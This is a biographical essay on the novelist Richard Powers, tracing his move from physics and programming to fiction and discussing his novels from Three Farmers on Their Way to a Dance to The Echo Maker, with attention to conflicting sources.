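# Richard Powers: a career from physics and programming to the Pulitzer Prize

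## Physics, English and programming, 1957–1980

Richard Powers (born 1957) is an American novelist who has published fourteen novels since 1985 and won the National Book Award for *The Echo Maker* and the Pulitzer Prize for *The Overstory*. He entered university to study physics, took his degrees in rhetoric and English, and then worked as a computer programmer, with no settled plan to become a writer.

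### Chicago and Bangkok

Powers is the fourth of five children of a homemaker and a school principal. He lived first in Evanston, just north of Chicago, and then in the nearby suburb of Lincolnwood. The neighborhood was heavily Jewish, and on the high holy days the Powers children were almost the only ones in school. The literary scholar Dewey writes in *Biography*, on Powers's website, that this left the boy feeling not quite native to the place. Powers told Williams in the interview *The Last Generalist* (1999) that his father, a working-class man from the south side of Chicago, encouraged the children to distrust received wisdom.

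When Powers was eleven, his father took a job with the International School of Bangkok, and the family moved to Thailand for about five years. The Vietnam War was at its height. American servicemen came to Bangkok on leave, and Thailand, as Powers remembers it, had come to depend on the trade the war brought. He was young enough to pick up the language at once. Powers told Williams he thought these years had given him a political sense, and that living in so different a culture at that age had confirmed his feeling of distance from the life he might otherwise have led. He also became a serious musician there, playing and singing in school ensembles that toured Asia.

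As a boy, Powers assumed that he would become a scientist. Dewey connects this assumption with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched a few months after his birth, which set off a panicked American interest in science. Powers preferred nonfiction to stories and read Darwin's *Voyage of the Beagle* in fourth grade. His intended field changed from oceanography to paleontology, then archaeology, and finally physics. He mentioned oceanography only in passing to Williams, but gave it more importance twenty-five years later in an interview with Ciabattari, *Richard Powers on Chronicling Our Relationship with Nature and Technology*. There he said that his sister Peg gave him a book on coral reefs for his tenth birthday, that he was diving on reefs off Thailand a year later, and that from eleven to sixteen he was certain he would become a marine scientist. He was discussing *Playground* (2024), a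 novel about the oceans that grew out of his memory of that gift, and the subject may have sharpened his recollection.

### Leaving physics

Powers came back to the United States at sixteen and finished high school in what he described to Salon (1998) as a rural Illinois town. In 1975 he enrolled as a physics major at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign.

Powers gave up physics partly because of his temperament. As a boy he enjoyed solving problems of any kind and made no great distinction between fields, though he thought he was much better at mathematics and science than at anything verbal. But every step deeper into one subject meant leaving others that he loved. He wanted to be "the last generalist", and for a long time he thought physics would let him. Physics, and cosmology especially, has a reputation as the most fundamental kind of knowledge, so someone who wants what Powers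 calls the "aerial view" of how everything fits together might well start there.

Physics owes its success, Powers told Williams, to reductionism, which explains a thing by dividing it into ever smaller parts, each with its own specialists. Physicists drop every assumption they can do without, split off a piece of the problem small enough to solve, and then split it again. The resulting fields are so narrow that Powers thought "specialization" too large a word for them. A professional physicist has to spend a working life on one small part of a subject whose laws may apply everywhere. Powers borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one. He had hoped to become a fox, and he grew claustrophobic in a discipline that demanded "total devotion to hedgehoggism".

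Powers called the success of the method enormous, and later in the same conversation he said that intellectual specialization had made human beings successful as a species. He was bothered by the effects of specialization, not by how physicists did their work. Scientists themselves, he said, could by then understand only two or three of every ten journal articles in their own discipline. But he left physics as an undergraduate, so he was judging the career without any experience of research. In *Earthly Powers*, an interview from 1998 (Marcus, 2006), he said he saw that he would have to close as many doors in physics as in any other discipline. If that is right, changing departments could not have solved the problem.

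At the time, however, literature looked like an exception. Powers took an honors seminar with Robert Schneider, whom Dewey describes as a charismatic teacher and accomplished Freudian critic, and it persuaded him that literary study would give him the overview that physics had not. He reasoned that literature seemed to be about everything, so a good critic would have to become an expert in the big picture. He expected to earn his living as a critic and professor.

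Accounts differ on when Powers switched from physics to English. Some say it was in his first semester. Dewey places it after Schneider's seminar but gives no date, while Shuman's *Richard Powers* (2024) says he majored in physics for two years. Shuman is not reliable on details, since he also credits Powers with a Nobel Prize he has never won. Powers says only that the claustrophobia came on "pretty quickly".

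Sources also differ on the subject of his first degree, which he took in 1978. Dewey writes "English/rhetoric", while Peterson (2010), in *The accidental novelist*, an article for Illinois alumni, says he switched to English literature. Powers told Williams that the degree was in rhetoric, with a concentration in mathematics and physics. His own account is preferable, and it may also explain the confusion over timing. If he gave up the physics major early but kept taking enough courses for a concentration, a later biographer could easily have thought he had majored in physics for two years.

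### Stopping at the master's degree

Powers stayed at Illinois for graduate study in English. By then he loved Thomas Hardy and the European modernists, including Proust, Mann and Joyce. But professional literary study disappointed him much as physics had. He came to think that criticism had taken reductionism as its model, and that critics risked learning more and more about ever narrower subjects.

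Powers's father died of cancer when Powers was twenty-one and in his first year of graduate school. Powers remembers a seminar on prosody, the study of meter and verse form, in which the class discussed Edwin Arlington Robinson's "How Annandale Went Out", a sonnet about euthanasia spoken by a physician who was also the dying man's friend. After half an hour, he realized that nobody had mentioned death, suffering or euthanasia. He told Williams that there had been "a massive disconnection" between life and the study of art. He decided to finish the master's degree, leave, and make a living.

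The seminar discussed the poem's verse form and left its subject alone, which is close to what Powers was objecting to. Physicists do the same with a problem when they separate out the part their training can handle. The poem's subject was what mattered most to Powers, whose father died that year. Still, a seminar on prosody exists to discuss verse form, and a reader can learn a great deal about how a poem works by leaving its subject alone for a while.

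Powers has not always included the anecdote in his account. When Marcus asked why he had not gone on to a doctorate, he had just said that professionalization made it impossible to keep the aerial view in literature too, and he did not mention his father. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since the seminar had shown him this narrowing applied to something he cared about, and a doctorate would have taken him further into it. He told Williams that he would not find what he needed in the discipline, at least not as it existed then.

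Sources also disagree on the date of the master's degree. The Paris Review (2002) gives 1979, and Dewey says that Powers completed the degree late in that year. Peterson and Shuman both give 1980, as does the MacArthur Foundation's profile, *Richard Powers* (1989). He probably finished the work in 1979 and received the degree in 1980. Shuman reports that Powers entered the master's program in the autumn of 1978 and held teaching assistantships for three semesters. Three semesters from that autumn end in December 1979, and Dewey says that Powers moved to Boston in January 1980.

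### PLATO

Programming, which Powers had taught himself for amusement, was the most marketable skill he took to Boston. Don Bitzer, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, and his colleagues had been developing PLATO (Programmed Logic for Automated Teaching Operations), a networked educational computer system, at Illinois since 1960. The University of Illinois' *PLATO and the Genesis of Computer Learning* (2020) describes an early lesson in which a student paged through material on a screen and typed answers to questions. After a correct answer, the student could go on. After a wrong one, the student had to try again and could ask for more explanation. Students could work at their own speed.

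By the time Powers arrived, PLATO had expanded beyond the single classroom where it started. Its terminals had flat plasma screens that glowed orange, and telephone lines connected them to a central mainframe that supplied the lessons and tests, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Friendly Orange Glow*, Brian Dear's history of the system. After PLATO changed mainframes in 1972, up to 1,000 people could use it at once.

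Powers first used PLATO for assignments in his physics, chemistry and mathematics courses. The machines intrigued him, and at weekends, when he might have gone to a movie, he went to the computer labs to "look under the hood". He learned to program by figuring out how they worked, and mentions no formal training.

PLATO was an unusually open system. According to the University of Illinois, students had access to the same tools as the people who wrote the courses, so a curious user could move from taking lessons to building programs, and many did. David Woolley, one of Bitzer's students, wrote Notes, a message system that was a forerunner of the online forum. Other users wrote a chat program and some of the first networked multiplayer games. Between 1975 and 1978, when Powers was an undergraduate, games made up more than 20 percent of all use. The university shut them down at peak hours to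 give coursework priority but let students play at night and on weekends.

### Boston

Powers found that employers in Boston cared more about his ability to program computers than his ability to analyze literary texts. He told Williams that his first job was with a data processing company and that it led to a couple of others. He told The Paris Review that he had been doing computer operations for a credit union. These may be the same job or two successive ones. The firm in *The Gold Bug Variations* (1991), where two of the main characters tend computers on the second shift, comes "wholesale" from this experience.

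Vorda writes in *Small, Light, Portable Universes* that Powers also worked as a night watchman in a museum, and Freeman lists technical writing among his jobs in *Richard Powers*. Powers mentioned neither job to Williams, Marcus or The Paris Review. He told all three that he visited Boston's Museum of Fine Arts on Saturdays, because he lived nearby and could get in free before noon. The watchman's job may be a garbled version of this story. Freeman's profile is also inconsistent about where Powers studied, naming the University of Chicago in one paragraph and Illinois in another.

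Powers has said that programming paid his rent without using up the energy he needed for reading and, before long, for writing. He has also said that it taught him something about business and finance, which became subjects of his fiction. He valued what he called the "actual intellectual discipline" of programming, and he told Freeman that it had given him many ways of thinking about form and structure as a writer of fiction.

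He did not spell out those ways, and the claim is easy to overstate, but some of his other remarks make it more concrete. Programmers talk of designing from the top down or from the bottom up, and Powers used the same terms when he told Marcus how he writes a novel. In his account, theme and research work downward, gathering detail, while the characters work upward and do things the author did not expect. The two never meet on the first pass, so the writer has to revise until they do. He did not say that he got the terms from computing, but a former programmer would have known them.

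The way he revised his first novel, *Three Farmers on Their Way to a Dance* (1985), is firmer evidence. He told Neilson (1998) that he wrote primitive routines to measure words per sentence, syllables per word, and how often he used complex or compound sentences. He ran the book through them a chapter at a time and adjusted the prose until each of the novel's three narrative frames had a distinct profile. He could then tell from the figures alone which frame a chapter belonged to. He had great fun with this but never tried anything similar again. It was hardly a method, but it does show that as a beginner he treated a manuscript as something he could test and debug.

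Outside work, he read for pleasure the books he had hoped to read in graduate school but could not. They included a history of the First World War, biographies of Henry Ford and Sarah Bernhardt, studies of modernism, and essays by the German critic Walter Benjamin. After about a year of this reading, he saw a photograph by August Sander at the museum. Two days later, he gave notice at his job to write a novel, which he would support with freelance programming.

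## The first novels and the MacArthur Fellowship, 1980–1992

### The photograph

The Museum of Fine Arts was showing the first American retrospective of August Sander, a German photographer whom Powers believed he had never heard of. A picture near the entrance showed three young men in Sunday suits looking back over their shoulders at the camera. Powers told Williams that they seemed to have been waiting seventy years for him to return their gaze. The caption described them as young farmers from the Westerwald, a rural part of western Germany, on their way to a dance in 1914. Powers felt at once that they were on their way to the war that broke out that summer.

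Powers saw more in the photograph than a visitor who knew only when the war began, because of what he had been reading. He knew from a history of the First World War what the farmers would soon face, and he had read about the rise of mass production in biographies of Henry Ford. He had also read Walter Benjamin's essay "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction", which dealt with pictures that machines can copy without limit, such as photographs. Benjamin held that such copying changed how ordinary people responded to art. He also held, in a passage that Piep (2016) discusses in *World War I and the Idea of Progress in Powers's Three Farmers*, that modern war proved society too immature to handle its own technology. The essay thus connected photography with mechanized war, and this photograph showed three men of fighting age. Powers called it "the birth photograph of the twentieth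 century". He saw it on a Saturday and gave two weeks' notice at work the following Monday.

Powers told this story in much the same words to Marcus, Williams and The Paris Review, some seventeen years or more after the event, and stories tend to get neater with retelling. He did admit to Williams that the finished novel was close to the book he had imagined in the museum, but not exactly the same.

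### Six-week jobs

Powers had given up a salaried job but still programmed for a living. He told The Paris Review that demand for programmers was so high in the early 1980s that he could take a job for six weeks, save the money, write for a few months, and then look for another job.

One client was an exiled Spanish prince, a grandson of the last king before the civil war, who had once been in line for the throne and now worked as a trader in the United States. Powers wrote him a program for hedging with options, which are rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price by a certain date. A trader can limit the risk of holding one option by taking an opposing position in another, and the program helped work out these positions in real time as prices moved. Powers estimated in passing that it was one of the very first programs of its kind. When the interviewer suggested that he might have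 become a billionaire, he answered that he had a book to write.

Programming also gave him some practice for writing novels. He told Brockes (2003), in *Magic powers*, that a program is like a troupe of circus animals that have to coordinate their stunts. Each part does its own trick and signals to the others, and the result is larger than any of them. He said programming had taught him to "think structurally and locally at the same time", which he needed to do in a long novel.

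### *Three Farmers on Their Way to a Dance*

Powers spent about two years writing the book by hand on yellow legal pads and then typing it into a personal computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. He was twenty-four, and he told Neilson he felt certain that nobody would read it and he would never get to write another, so he put in every idea he had ever had.

The novel tells parallel stories in alternating chapters. Shuman describes its twenty-seven chapters as arranged in groups of three. A narrator known only as P- comes across Sander's photograph between trains in Detroit and becomes obsessed with finding out about it. His chapters contain most of the book's essays, on Ford, the actress Sarah Bernhardt, Benjamin and the war. He learns the photographer's name and the date and place of the picture, but these facts do not satisfy him. Eventually he visits Mrs. Schreck, an old Dutch immigrant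 who cleans his office and has claimed that she was once engaged to one of the farmers. She confesses that she never knew them and that, needing a story, she made one up to fit the picture.

The farmers, Hubert, Adolphe and Peter, have their own storyline, written as a comic historical novel. Hubert and Adolphe die before they see combat. Peter escapes to neutral Holland, takes a false identity, and becomes a newspaper correspondent in Paris, though he can barely write. A photograph of him beside Henry Ford makes him briefly famous. Ford has just sailed to Norway with a shipload of prominent Americans in a failed attempt to end the war.

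The remaining story takes place in Boston in 1984. Peter Mays, who writes for a computer trade magazine, glimpses a red-haired woman in a parade and goes looking for her. The search leads him to his mother's attic, where he finds Sander's photograph, a clipping about Ford's peace mission and a promissory note from Ford. He wrongly concludes that he is the great-grandson of the farmer Peter. In the farmers' chapters, his great-grandmother only flirts with Peter, and she names him as the father because she is pregnant and poor.

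Mays and Mrs. Schreck have therefore done the same thing with the same picture, and P-, who has only a few facts, is not in a much better position. Powers told Pellegrin, in the interview *Only the Conversation Matters*, that the three frames "form a kind of triangulation, inventing one another". He wanted readers to find that lecturing, personal experience and comedy each failed as a way of knowing the past and depended on the others. P- uses a more everyday comparison, the stereoscope, which combines two flat pictures taken from slightly different positions into one with depth.

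Readers may wonder how much they can learn about the war from storytellers who keep making things up. In one of P-'s essays, Powers answers that nobody can observe a thing without getting involved with it, but that this does not entitle the observer to invent. A zoologist filming apes in the wild has to admit that the camera affects them, but still may not make up the figures. This argument works well enough for zoology, but it is harder to apply to Mrs. Schreck, who did invent things and whom the novel treats kindly.

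Piep has a different objection. He thinks the novel breaks up the idea of history as steady progress but fails to show how knowing the past could lead anyone to change the present. Near the end, Mays tries to write a call for peace to send to celebrities, clergy and names from the phone book. By two o'clock he has written only one sentence, about keeping the boys out of the trenches by Christmas. Piep reads this as a failure of the book, but he also observes that Mays is repeating Ford's hopeless voyage. Since Powers gave Ford so much space, he may well have intended the parallel. If so, the novel is more pessimistic than Piep wants, which is not quite the same fault.

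*Three Farmers on Their Way to a Dance* came out in August 1985, when Powers was twenty-eight. Kirkus Reviews (1985) called it "obsessive, witty, moving, sometimes tedious, often electrifying" and an auspicious debut. The reviewer liked the scenes of contemporary Americans so much that they wanted to hurry through the theorizing in between. The blurbs on the novel's page on Powers's website include the Kirkus sentence with "sometimes tedious" removed and no ellipsis to mark the cut.

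The novel was a finalist for the National Book Critics Circle Award. It also won the Rosenthal Award of the American Academy and Institute of Arts and Letters and a special citation from the PEN/Hemingway Award, which honors first books of fiction. The Paris Review reports glowing reviews, while Bissell, in the Boston Review, remembers a "cautious reception" that did the book little justice. The prizes support The Paris Review's account, though the Kirkus reviewer had doubts despite admiring the book.

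Physics and literary criticism had both required Powers to specialize, but he found that a novelist did not have to choose a field. He told Brockes that he could live for two years as a German farmer or a molecular geneticist, and that in this work "being a dilettante was actually an asset".

### The Netherlands and *Prisoner's Dilemma*

Powers told Marcus that he drafted his second novel in the United States and finished it after moving to the Netherlands. He settled in Heerlen, a coal-mining town in the far south, within cycling distance of Germany and Belgium. Dewey gives several reasons for the move. Powers had found, to his surprise, that he could live by writing, and he wanted to get away from the distractions of his first success. The region's mixture of languages and dialects attracted him more strongly. He also wanted distance from his material, since he was finishing the book he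 has called his most American.

Shuman dates the stay from 1987 to 1992, but Powers remembered "almost six years". The longer figure is a little more plausible because *Prisoner's Dilemma* appeared in March 1988, and a publisher would have needed the finished manuscript well before that.

*Prisoner's Dilemma* takes its title from a puzzle in game theory in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Eddie Hobson, a retired history teacher in DeKalb, Illinois, has brought up four children on riddles and quizzes. He has fainting fits that he refuses to let a doctor diagnose, and he spends his time dictating tapes about an imaginary town called Hobstown. In the tapes, he gives Walt Disney a Japanese mother, and Disney enters an internment camp for Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Hobson's illness turns out to be connected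 to the first atomic test, which he saw in the New Mexico desert in 1945.

Powers described *Prisoner's Dilemma* to The Paris Review as a memorial to his sick father. Kirkus Reviews (1988) called Hobson "the last generalist", a phrase Powers used ten years later to describe his own ambitions. In the novel, Hobson's restless curiosity has left him "fiercely alone and lost", so Powers evidently knew the ideal's drawbacks as well as its attractions. Kirkus called the book luminous, and Publishers Weekly (1988) praised the way each member of the family came to life. The critic Tom LeClair, in a New Republic review quoted in the reference entry *Powers, Richard 1957–*, thought the novel more mature and assured than *Three Farmers*.

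### The MacArthur Fellowship

The MacArthur Foundation made Powers a fellow in the summer of 1989, when he was thirty-two and had published two novels. According to the foundation, he was living in Heerlen at the time.

More than a hundred people secretly nominated candidates that year, and a committee of thirteen, also anonymous, reviewed the names. Flax (1989), in *Two Teachers, Teen-Newspaper Creator Wins 5-Year MacArthur Genius Award*, reported that the 29 new fellows would each receive between $150,000 and $375,000 over five years and would not have to account for how they spent it. The amount depended on age. Simon, in *Scientist-Recipients Treasure Freedom As MacArthur Fellowships' Biggest Asset*, explains that the following year's fellows, whose awards had the same range, received $30,000 a year at age 21 and $1,000 more for each additional year of age, plus health insurance. On that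 scale, a 32-year-old would get $41,000 a year, or a little over $200,000 in all.

The MacArthur grant supported Powers while he wrote *The Gold Bug Variations*, a 639-page novel that required him to learn molecular biology. He had begun the novel after finishing *Prisoner's Dilemma*, so he was probably already working on it when the grant arrived. The grant gave him five years' income, whereas he had paid for his first book six weeks at a time.

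### *The Gold Bug Variations*

The order of the four chemical bases in DNA encodes the instructions for building proteins. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the shape of the molecule in 1953, but nobody yet knew how to read the instructions. Powers's hero, Stuart Ressler, joins a team at the University of Illinois in 1957 that is trying to decipher them. He falls in love with a married colleague, Jeanette Koss, who gives him a recording of Bach's *Goldberg Variations*. He comes close to solving the problem and then drops out of science. A quarter of a century later, he is working nights at a data-processing firm in Brooklyn. His coworker Franklin Todd and a librarian, Jan O'Deigh, try to find out what happened to him, and they also fall in love.

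For Powers, genetics and Bach's music both produce enormous variety from very little. Every creature on earth uses the same four bases, and Bach derived thirty variations from the bass line of one short aria. Powers told Pellegrin that he had to strip his own story down to equally small particulars before he could vary it, so he used four people, in two couples, whose love affairs wind around each other like the two strands of DNA. He also borrowed Bach's layout. Shuman counts thirty chapters and the Los Angeles Times' *Take the DNA Train* counts thirty-two, presumably because the aria comes before the first variation and again after the last. The novel's title also draws on Edgar Allan Poe's "The Gold Bug", a story about breaking a code.

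As Powers explained it to Neilson, the plot follows two educations. O'Deigh decides that she can't understand Ressler without understanding his science, so she quits the library and spends a year studying "ever lower-level codes, down to the molecular one". Ressler starts at the molecular level but keeps encountering codes he can't break down, among them sex, morals and the politics of the 1950s, and he ends up a composer. Programmers use "low-level" for instructions close to the machine, and Powers applies the term here to chemistry.

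Powers also drew on computing for the setting, modeling the Brooklyn firm on his early jobs in Boston. Toward the end, the main characters use the firm's computers to commit an elaborate fraud to help a sick colleague. Ressler's position there resembles Powers's at twenty-three, since both had left science and were tending computers while their real interests lay elsewhere. But Ressler had been a very promising working scientist, whereas Powers had left as an undergraduate.

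Ressler makes the book's main argument about science. During a winter weekend in a cabin, he and Todd disagree about genetic engineering. Ressler says that natural populations are mixed, and that people want to replace them with one superior strain that a single blight could destroy. He thinks science should aim at "reverence, not mastery". Todd asks why people should not use their new ability to work out consequences in advance. Powers told Neilson that he liked Ressler's distinction, though he knew that some scholars reject it because they think science in practice always serves business and power. He replied that this may be so, but that the fault then lies with how people organize research, not with the wish to know. He wanted institutions that could decide what to do with knowledge, but did not say what they would look like.

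Reviewers admired *The Gold Bug Variations* (1991), but many found it exhausting. Publishers Weekly's reviewer called it "dazzling and wearying in almost equal measure" and complained of arid jargon and learning displayed for its own sake, but doubted that the decade would bring another novel half as challenging. The Los Angeles Times reviewer predicted that many readers would skip the long stretches of science and music theory, and that others would find the book essential. Louis B. Jones was more critical in the New York Times Book Review. In the extracts that Powell's reprints, he found brilliant surface effects but no depth, wished for fewer puns, and thought the characters slight.

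Powers told Neilson that he wanted the prose to behave like genetic code, in which a small change in the letters can produce a new meaning. That explains the puns, but it won't help a reader who is tired of them by page 300. Jones's complaint about the characters is more serious, and critics disagreed about it. The Los Angeles Times said that Powers "makes his characters live". LeClair, in the reference entry *Powers, Richard*, judged the book the most profound American novel since 1987.

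*Time* named the novel its book of the year. It was also a finalist for the National Book Critics Circle Award and, according to Powers's website, a national bestseller. Powers left the Netherlands in 1992 and, after a residency at Sidney Sussex College, Cambridge, returned to Illinois with his next novel, *Operation Wandering Soul*, unfinished.

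## Illinois, Galatea 2.2 and the National Book Award, 1992–2010

### The Beckman Institute and the classroom

The University of Illinois invited Powers to return in 1992 as a writer-in-residence. Ted Brown, who headed the university's Beckman Institute for Advanced Science and Technology, helped arrange an office for him there. Powers spent a year listening to the researchers from different sciences who share the building. Physics had required him to specialize, but at Beckman he could follow several sciences at once.

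Powers told McGaughey (2006) that he gave up his office at the Beckman Institute after finishing *Galatea 2.2*, the novel that grew out of his year there, and moved back to the English department. In 1996 the university named him to its Swanlund Chair, an endowed professorship, and according to Dewey, it appointed him to its Center for Advanced Study in 1999. He also helped start the English department's Master of Fine Arts degree. In March 2005 he returned to the Beckman while writing *The Echo Maker*. According to a later notice from the University of Illinois News Bureau, he held a full-time faculty appointment in the institute's cognitive neuroscience group, though he called himself a lay bystander and "a fly on the wall".

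Powers had never taken an ordinary writing workshop, in which students read one another's stories and say what works. He told Williams that workshops were fine but needed supplementing, since nobody expects beginners to learn the violin alone and then have other self-taught beginners judge their playing. His own course in the techniques of fiction taught skills by having students play word games, do syntax exercises, imitate other writers' styles and take apart a few very good stories.

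Powers based this on a comparison with living things, which work at the level of the cell, the organ and the whole body at once. A story also has levels, from word choice through voice and character to meaning, and in a good story they all advance together. Beginners usually know what they want to tell (their breakups, he joked) but cannot yet control the small parts needed to tell it. Practicing one component at a time is a kind of reductionism, the method that had made him leave physics, but he seems to have had no objection to it as long as the parts were put back together.

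Bruce Michelson, a colleague in English, told Peterson that Powers sometimes talked with small groups of undergraduates late into the evening. Michelson was speaking to an alumni publication about a prizewinner, and he praised Powers's generosity rather than the results of the exercises.

### *Operation Wandering Soul*

The novel that Powers brought back unfinished began with a train trip in Germany. He told Morrow in *A Dialogue* (2000) that the German railways were selling 48 hours of unlimited travel for 50 marks, and he decided not to sleep until the time ran out. At four in the morning, in Hamelin, he puzzled out a plaque about the town's children, who had disappeared down that street in 1284. The plaque reminded him of his brother, who had been a surgical resident at a Los Angeles hospital when a gunman opened fire on a school playground. The staff saved two of the children who reached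 the emergency room.

*Operation Wandering Soul* (1993) takes place in a children's ward in "Angel City", where an exhausted medical resident named Richard Kraft is breaking down. The prose becomes manic along with him. Powers later told Neilson that this was "too much for a lot of readers" and that piling up horrors risked numbing them. The book was still a finalist for the National Book Award.

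### *Galatea 2.2*

Powers wrote his next novel in a much plainer style to correct the excesses of that one. He told McGaughey that he got the idea for it during his year at the Beckman. But when The Paris Review asked where his stories start, he mentioned meeting David Rumelhart at a conference in Chicago and hearing him describe neural networks years before the public knew about them. He may have taken the novel's machine from Rumelhart's description and its setting from the Beckman.

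Rumelhart was a psychologist who wrote the backpropagation paper with Geoffrey Hinton, as Fridman notes in *Jay McClelland*, an interview with one of Rumelhart's collaborators. Backpropagation is a way of training a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by links, each with a numerical strength. To teach a network to recognize handwritten letters, a programmer turns a picture of a letter into numbers and feeds them to the first layer of units. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each signal it receives by the strength of the link that carries it, adds up the products and passes on a result. The numbers from the last layer are the network's prediction.

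At first the links' strengths are random and the guess is worthless. The program compares the guess with the right answer and works backward from the error, calculating for each link whether strengthening or weakening it slightly would have reduced the error. It adjusts all the links slightly and goes on to the next example. After thousands of examples the guesses become good, although nobody has written a rule for what an A looks like, whereas Powers had to write the rules himself when he worked as a programmer.

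In *Galatea 2.2*, a writer called Richard Powers spends a year as the resident humanist at a large research center. Philip Lentz, a sarcastic neurologist, bets his colleagues that he can train a neural network to pass the master's examination in English. Lentz builds one version after another, and the writer reads great books to them. The last version, which he names Helen, asks about her sex, her race and why she exists. He eventually tells her the story of his own life. Then she learns from a newspaper report that a white man has beaten a Black man with a tire iron over a minor collision, and she wants nothing more to do with people. The examiners ask her to comment on lines spoken by Caliban, the outcast in *The Tempest*. She answers briefly and shuts herself down. The writer discovers that Lentz had also been testing him, to see whether he could teach a machine.

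No network in 1995 could do anything like this. Training requires a right answer to compare with each guess, and a poem does not come with one, so the fictional Powers has to provide it through conversation. The real Powers told Neilson that Helen was "less a machine than she is a reader's invention". The book is therefore a better guide to his ideas about reading than to the computing of its day, but people who studied the mind took it seriously, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sent him an eight-page fan letter. According to The Paris Review, the novel received nearly unanimous acclaim and brought Powers his widest readership up to then. It was a finalist for the National Book Critics Circle Award.

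Because the narrator of *Galatea 2.2* (1995) has the author's name, readers have often treated the book as a memoir. The critic John Sutherland, in "Paper or Plastic?" in the London Review of Books, noted that the two men were the same age and that everything else seemed to fit just as well. The publisher's summary calls the narrator a "fictional protagonist". Powers has confirmed in interviews that he came back from the Netherlands to a residency at Illinois, and that the novel's research center is a thinly disguised Beckman. The Paris Review treats the narrator's broken love affair as the author's own but does not quote him on it. One large difference is that the narrator spends months unable to get past the first line of a new book, whereas Powers finished one novel after his return and found the idea for another.

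Powers called Galatea 2.2 "autobiographical fiction" in the Neilson interview. The novel opens with a formula from Persian storytelling, "It was like so, but wasn't", and he told Pellegrin that this line summed up his attitude as a narrator. The novel can suggest questions for a biographer, who needs other sources to answer them.

### *Gain* and other parallel stories

Powers decided that the money that pays for everything else had finally defeated Helen. None of his novels had yet dealt with that subject, and he told Neilson that he therefore had to write at least one long book about business.

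*Gain* (1998), which alternates between two stories, is the simplest example of his parallel narratives. One story begins in Boston in 1830, when a family of merchants gets the secret of soapmaking from an Irish immigrant whose wife has died of cholera. Over 170 years their firm grows into Clare, a chemical company with 50,000 employees. The other story follows Laura Bodey, whom Salon describes as a divorced, 42-year-old mother of two. She lives in Lacewood, Illinois, a town that Clare dominates, and is dying of ovarian cancer.

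Powers pointed out to Williams that American law treats a corporation as an individual. The novel therefore has two main characters, but they exist on such different scales that they can never talk to each other. Powers keeps a class action in the background and has Clare send out settlement checks. He leaves out the trial that many novelists would have used to bring the two together, because he thought no verdict could give Laura redress or change the company's place in people's lives. The two stories connect through ordinary objects. When Laura decides to clear her house of everything Clare makes, she realizes within five minutes that she would have to pull up the floorboards.

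On its own, Laura's story would have looked like the domestic fiction of the 1980s, which Powers thought described private unhappiness brilliantly but left out its causes. The company's history supplies those causes. Alternating between a chemical company and a cancer patient also leads readers to conclude that one harmed the other, though the text does not argue this. Dewey calls the plant's carelessness the most likely cause of Laura's illness, while Powers told Williams that the link remains obscure because all anyone has is statistics. Powers describes the plot more exactly, but the form he chose encourages Dewey's reading. By his account, one reviewer called the book a one-note attack on corporations and another thought it glorified them.

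*Plowing the Dark* (2000) joins two stories that have little in common. In Seattle, a disillusioned painter named Adie Klarpol helps build a virtual-reality room, then learns that the same technology guides bombs in the Gulf War. In Beirut, militants hold an American teacher, Taimur Martin, in a cell for years, with only his imagination to occupy him. The book started with a lecture by Terry Waite, an English church envoy whom militants in Beirut had held for nearly five years. When someone in the audience asked what he had learned, Waite answered that people had lost the ability to engage in "productive solitude". Powers, who spent his days alone writing books for people to read alone, heard this as a justification of his work.

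Powers told Morrow that the two stories have no point of contact "except that each is fated to save the other". He compared them to a Dutch folktale he had already used in *Operation Wandering Soul*. An innkeeper's wife dreams of treasure outside the Amsterdam stock exchange and spends her savings on the journey. She finds nothing, and a broker laughs at her and says that he too has often dreamed of treasure, under a bed in a little country inn. She goes home and, in some versions, pulls up the floor and finds it. Each dream is useless to the dreamer but valuable to the other person, and Powers wanted his paired stories to work the same way.

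*The Time of Our Singing* (2003) is about race in twentieth-century America, seen through the three children of a white Jewish physicist and a Black singer. Two pursue classical music, and their sister turns to radical politics. Powers considered the book driven more by character and story than *The Gold Bug Variations*. It presents identity as something people keep improvising. He told Owens, in *Richard Powers's Narrative Impulse*, that this led him back to the scientific version of the question, which is how a brain puts together a self.

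### *The Echo Maker*

Powers found the rest of the idea for his next novel one spring around 2000, on the way to visit his mother in Arizona. He told Michod in *An Interview with Richard Powers* that he was driving through central Nebraska near sunset when he saw a bare field covered with birds three feet tall. He thought he was hallucinating and almost drove off the road. He took a motel room in Kearney, learned that the birds were sandhill cranes, and got up before dawn to watch them leave to feed.

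About half a million cranes gather every March on a short stretch of the Platte River. Powers told Michod that these were 80 percent of North America's migratory cranes. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *U. of I.'s Richard Powers wins National Book Award* (2006), he said they made up almost 90 percent of the world's migrating sandhill cranes. He began reading about cranes and traveling to see them. They mate for life and use landmarks to teach their young a route of thousands of miles, and they struck him as both eerily human and completely alien.

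He found the same mixture in Capgras syndrome, which he thinks he first noticed in the work of the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. People with this rare condition believe that impostors have replaced those closest to them, though they recognize everybody else. One common explanation is that the brain still identifies the face but no longer produces the usual feeling, and the patient invents an impostor to explain its absence. Powers cautioned that the syndrome can have different causes and may not be a single condition.

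In the novel, Mark Schluter, a 27-year-old slaughterhouse worker, overturns his truck near the Platte. He comes out of a coma convinced that the woman at his bedside is an actress playing his sister Karin. Karin writes to Gerald Weber, a neurologist famous for his case histories, who flies in from New York. Mark feels unchanged and thinks everyone around him has changed. Meanwhile, Weber's readers have started to accuse him of exploiting his patients. He has always thought of himself as compassionate, and he begins to wonder whether his sense of who he is is any more reliable than Mark's. In a subplot that Bookforum calls the center of the book's green politics, a developer and an activist fight over the cranes' remaining ground on the river. The title is an Ojibwe name for the crane, which Margaret Atwood's review in The New York Review of Books traces to the bird's loud call.

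Powers spent about a year reading case histories, another writing scenes, and eighteen months revising. He had done much of his research before he returned to the Beckman, so he went there to check his story against work in progress. He sat in on seminars and questioned researchers such as Neal Cohen, who described his own experience with H.M., a famous patient with severe memory loss. Powers said people there had corrected his preconceptions more often than he could count. He also watched how scientists behaved with one another, which he needed for Weber and could not have learned from journals.

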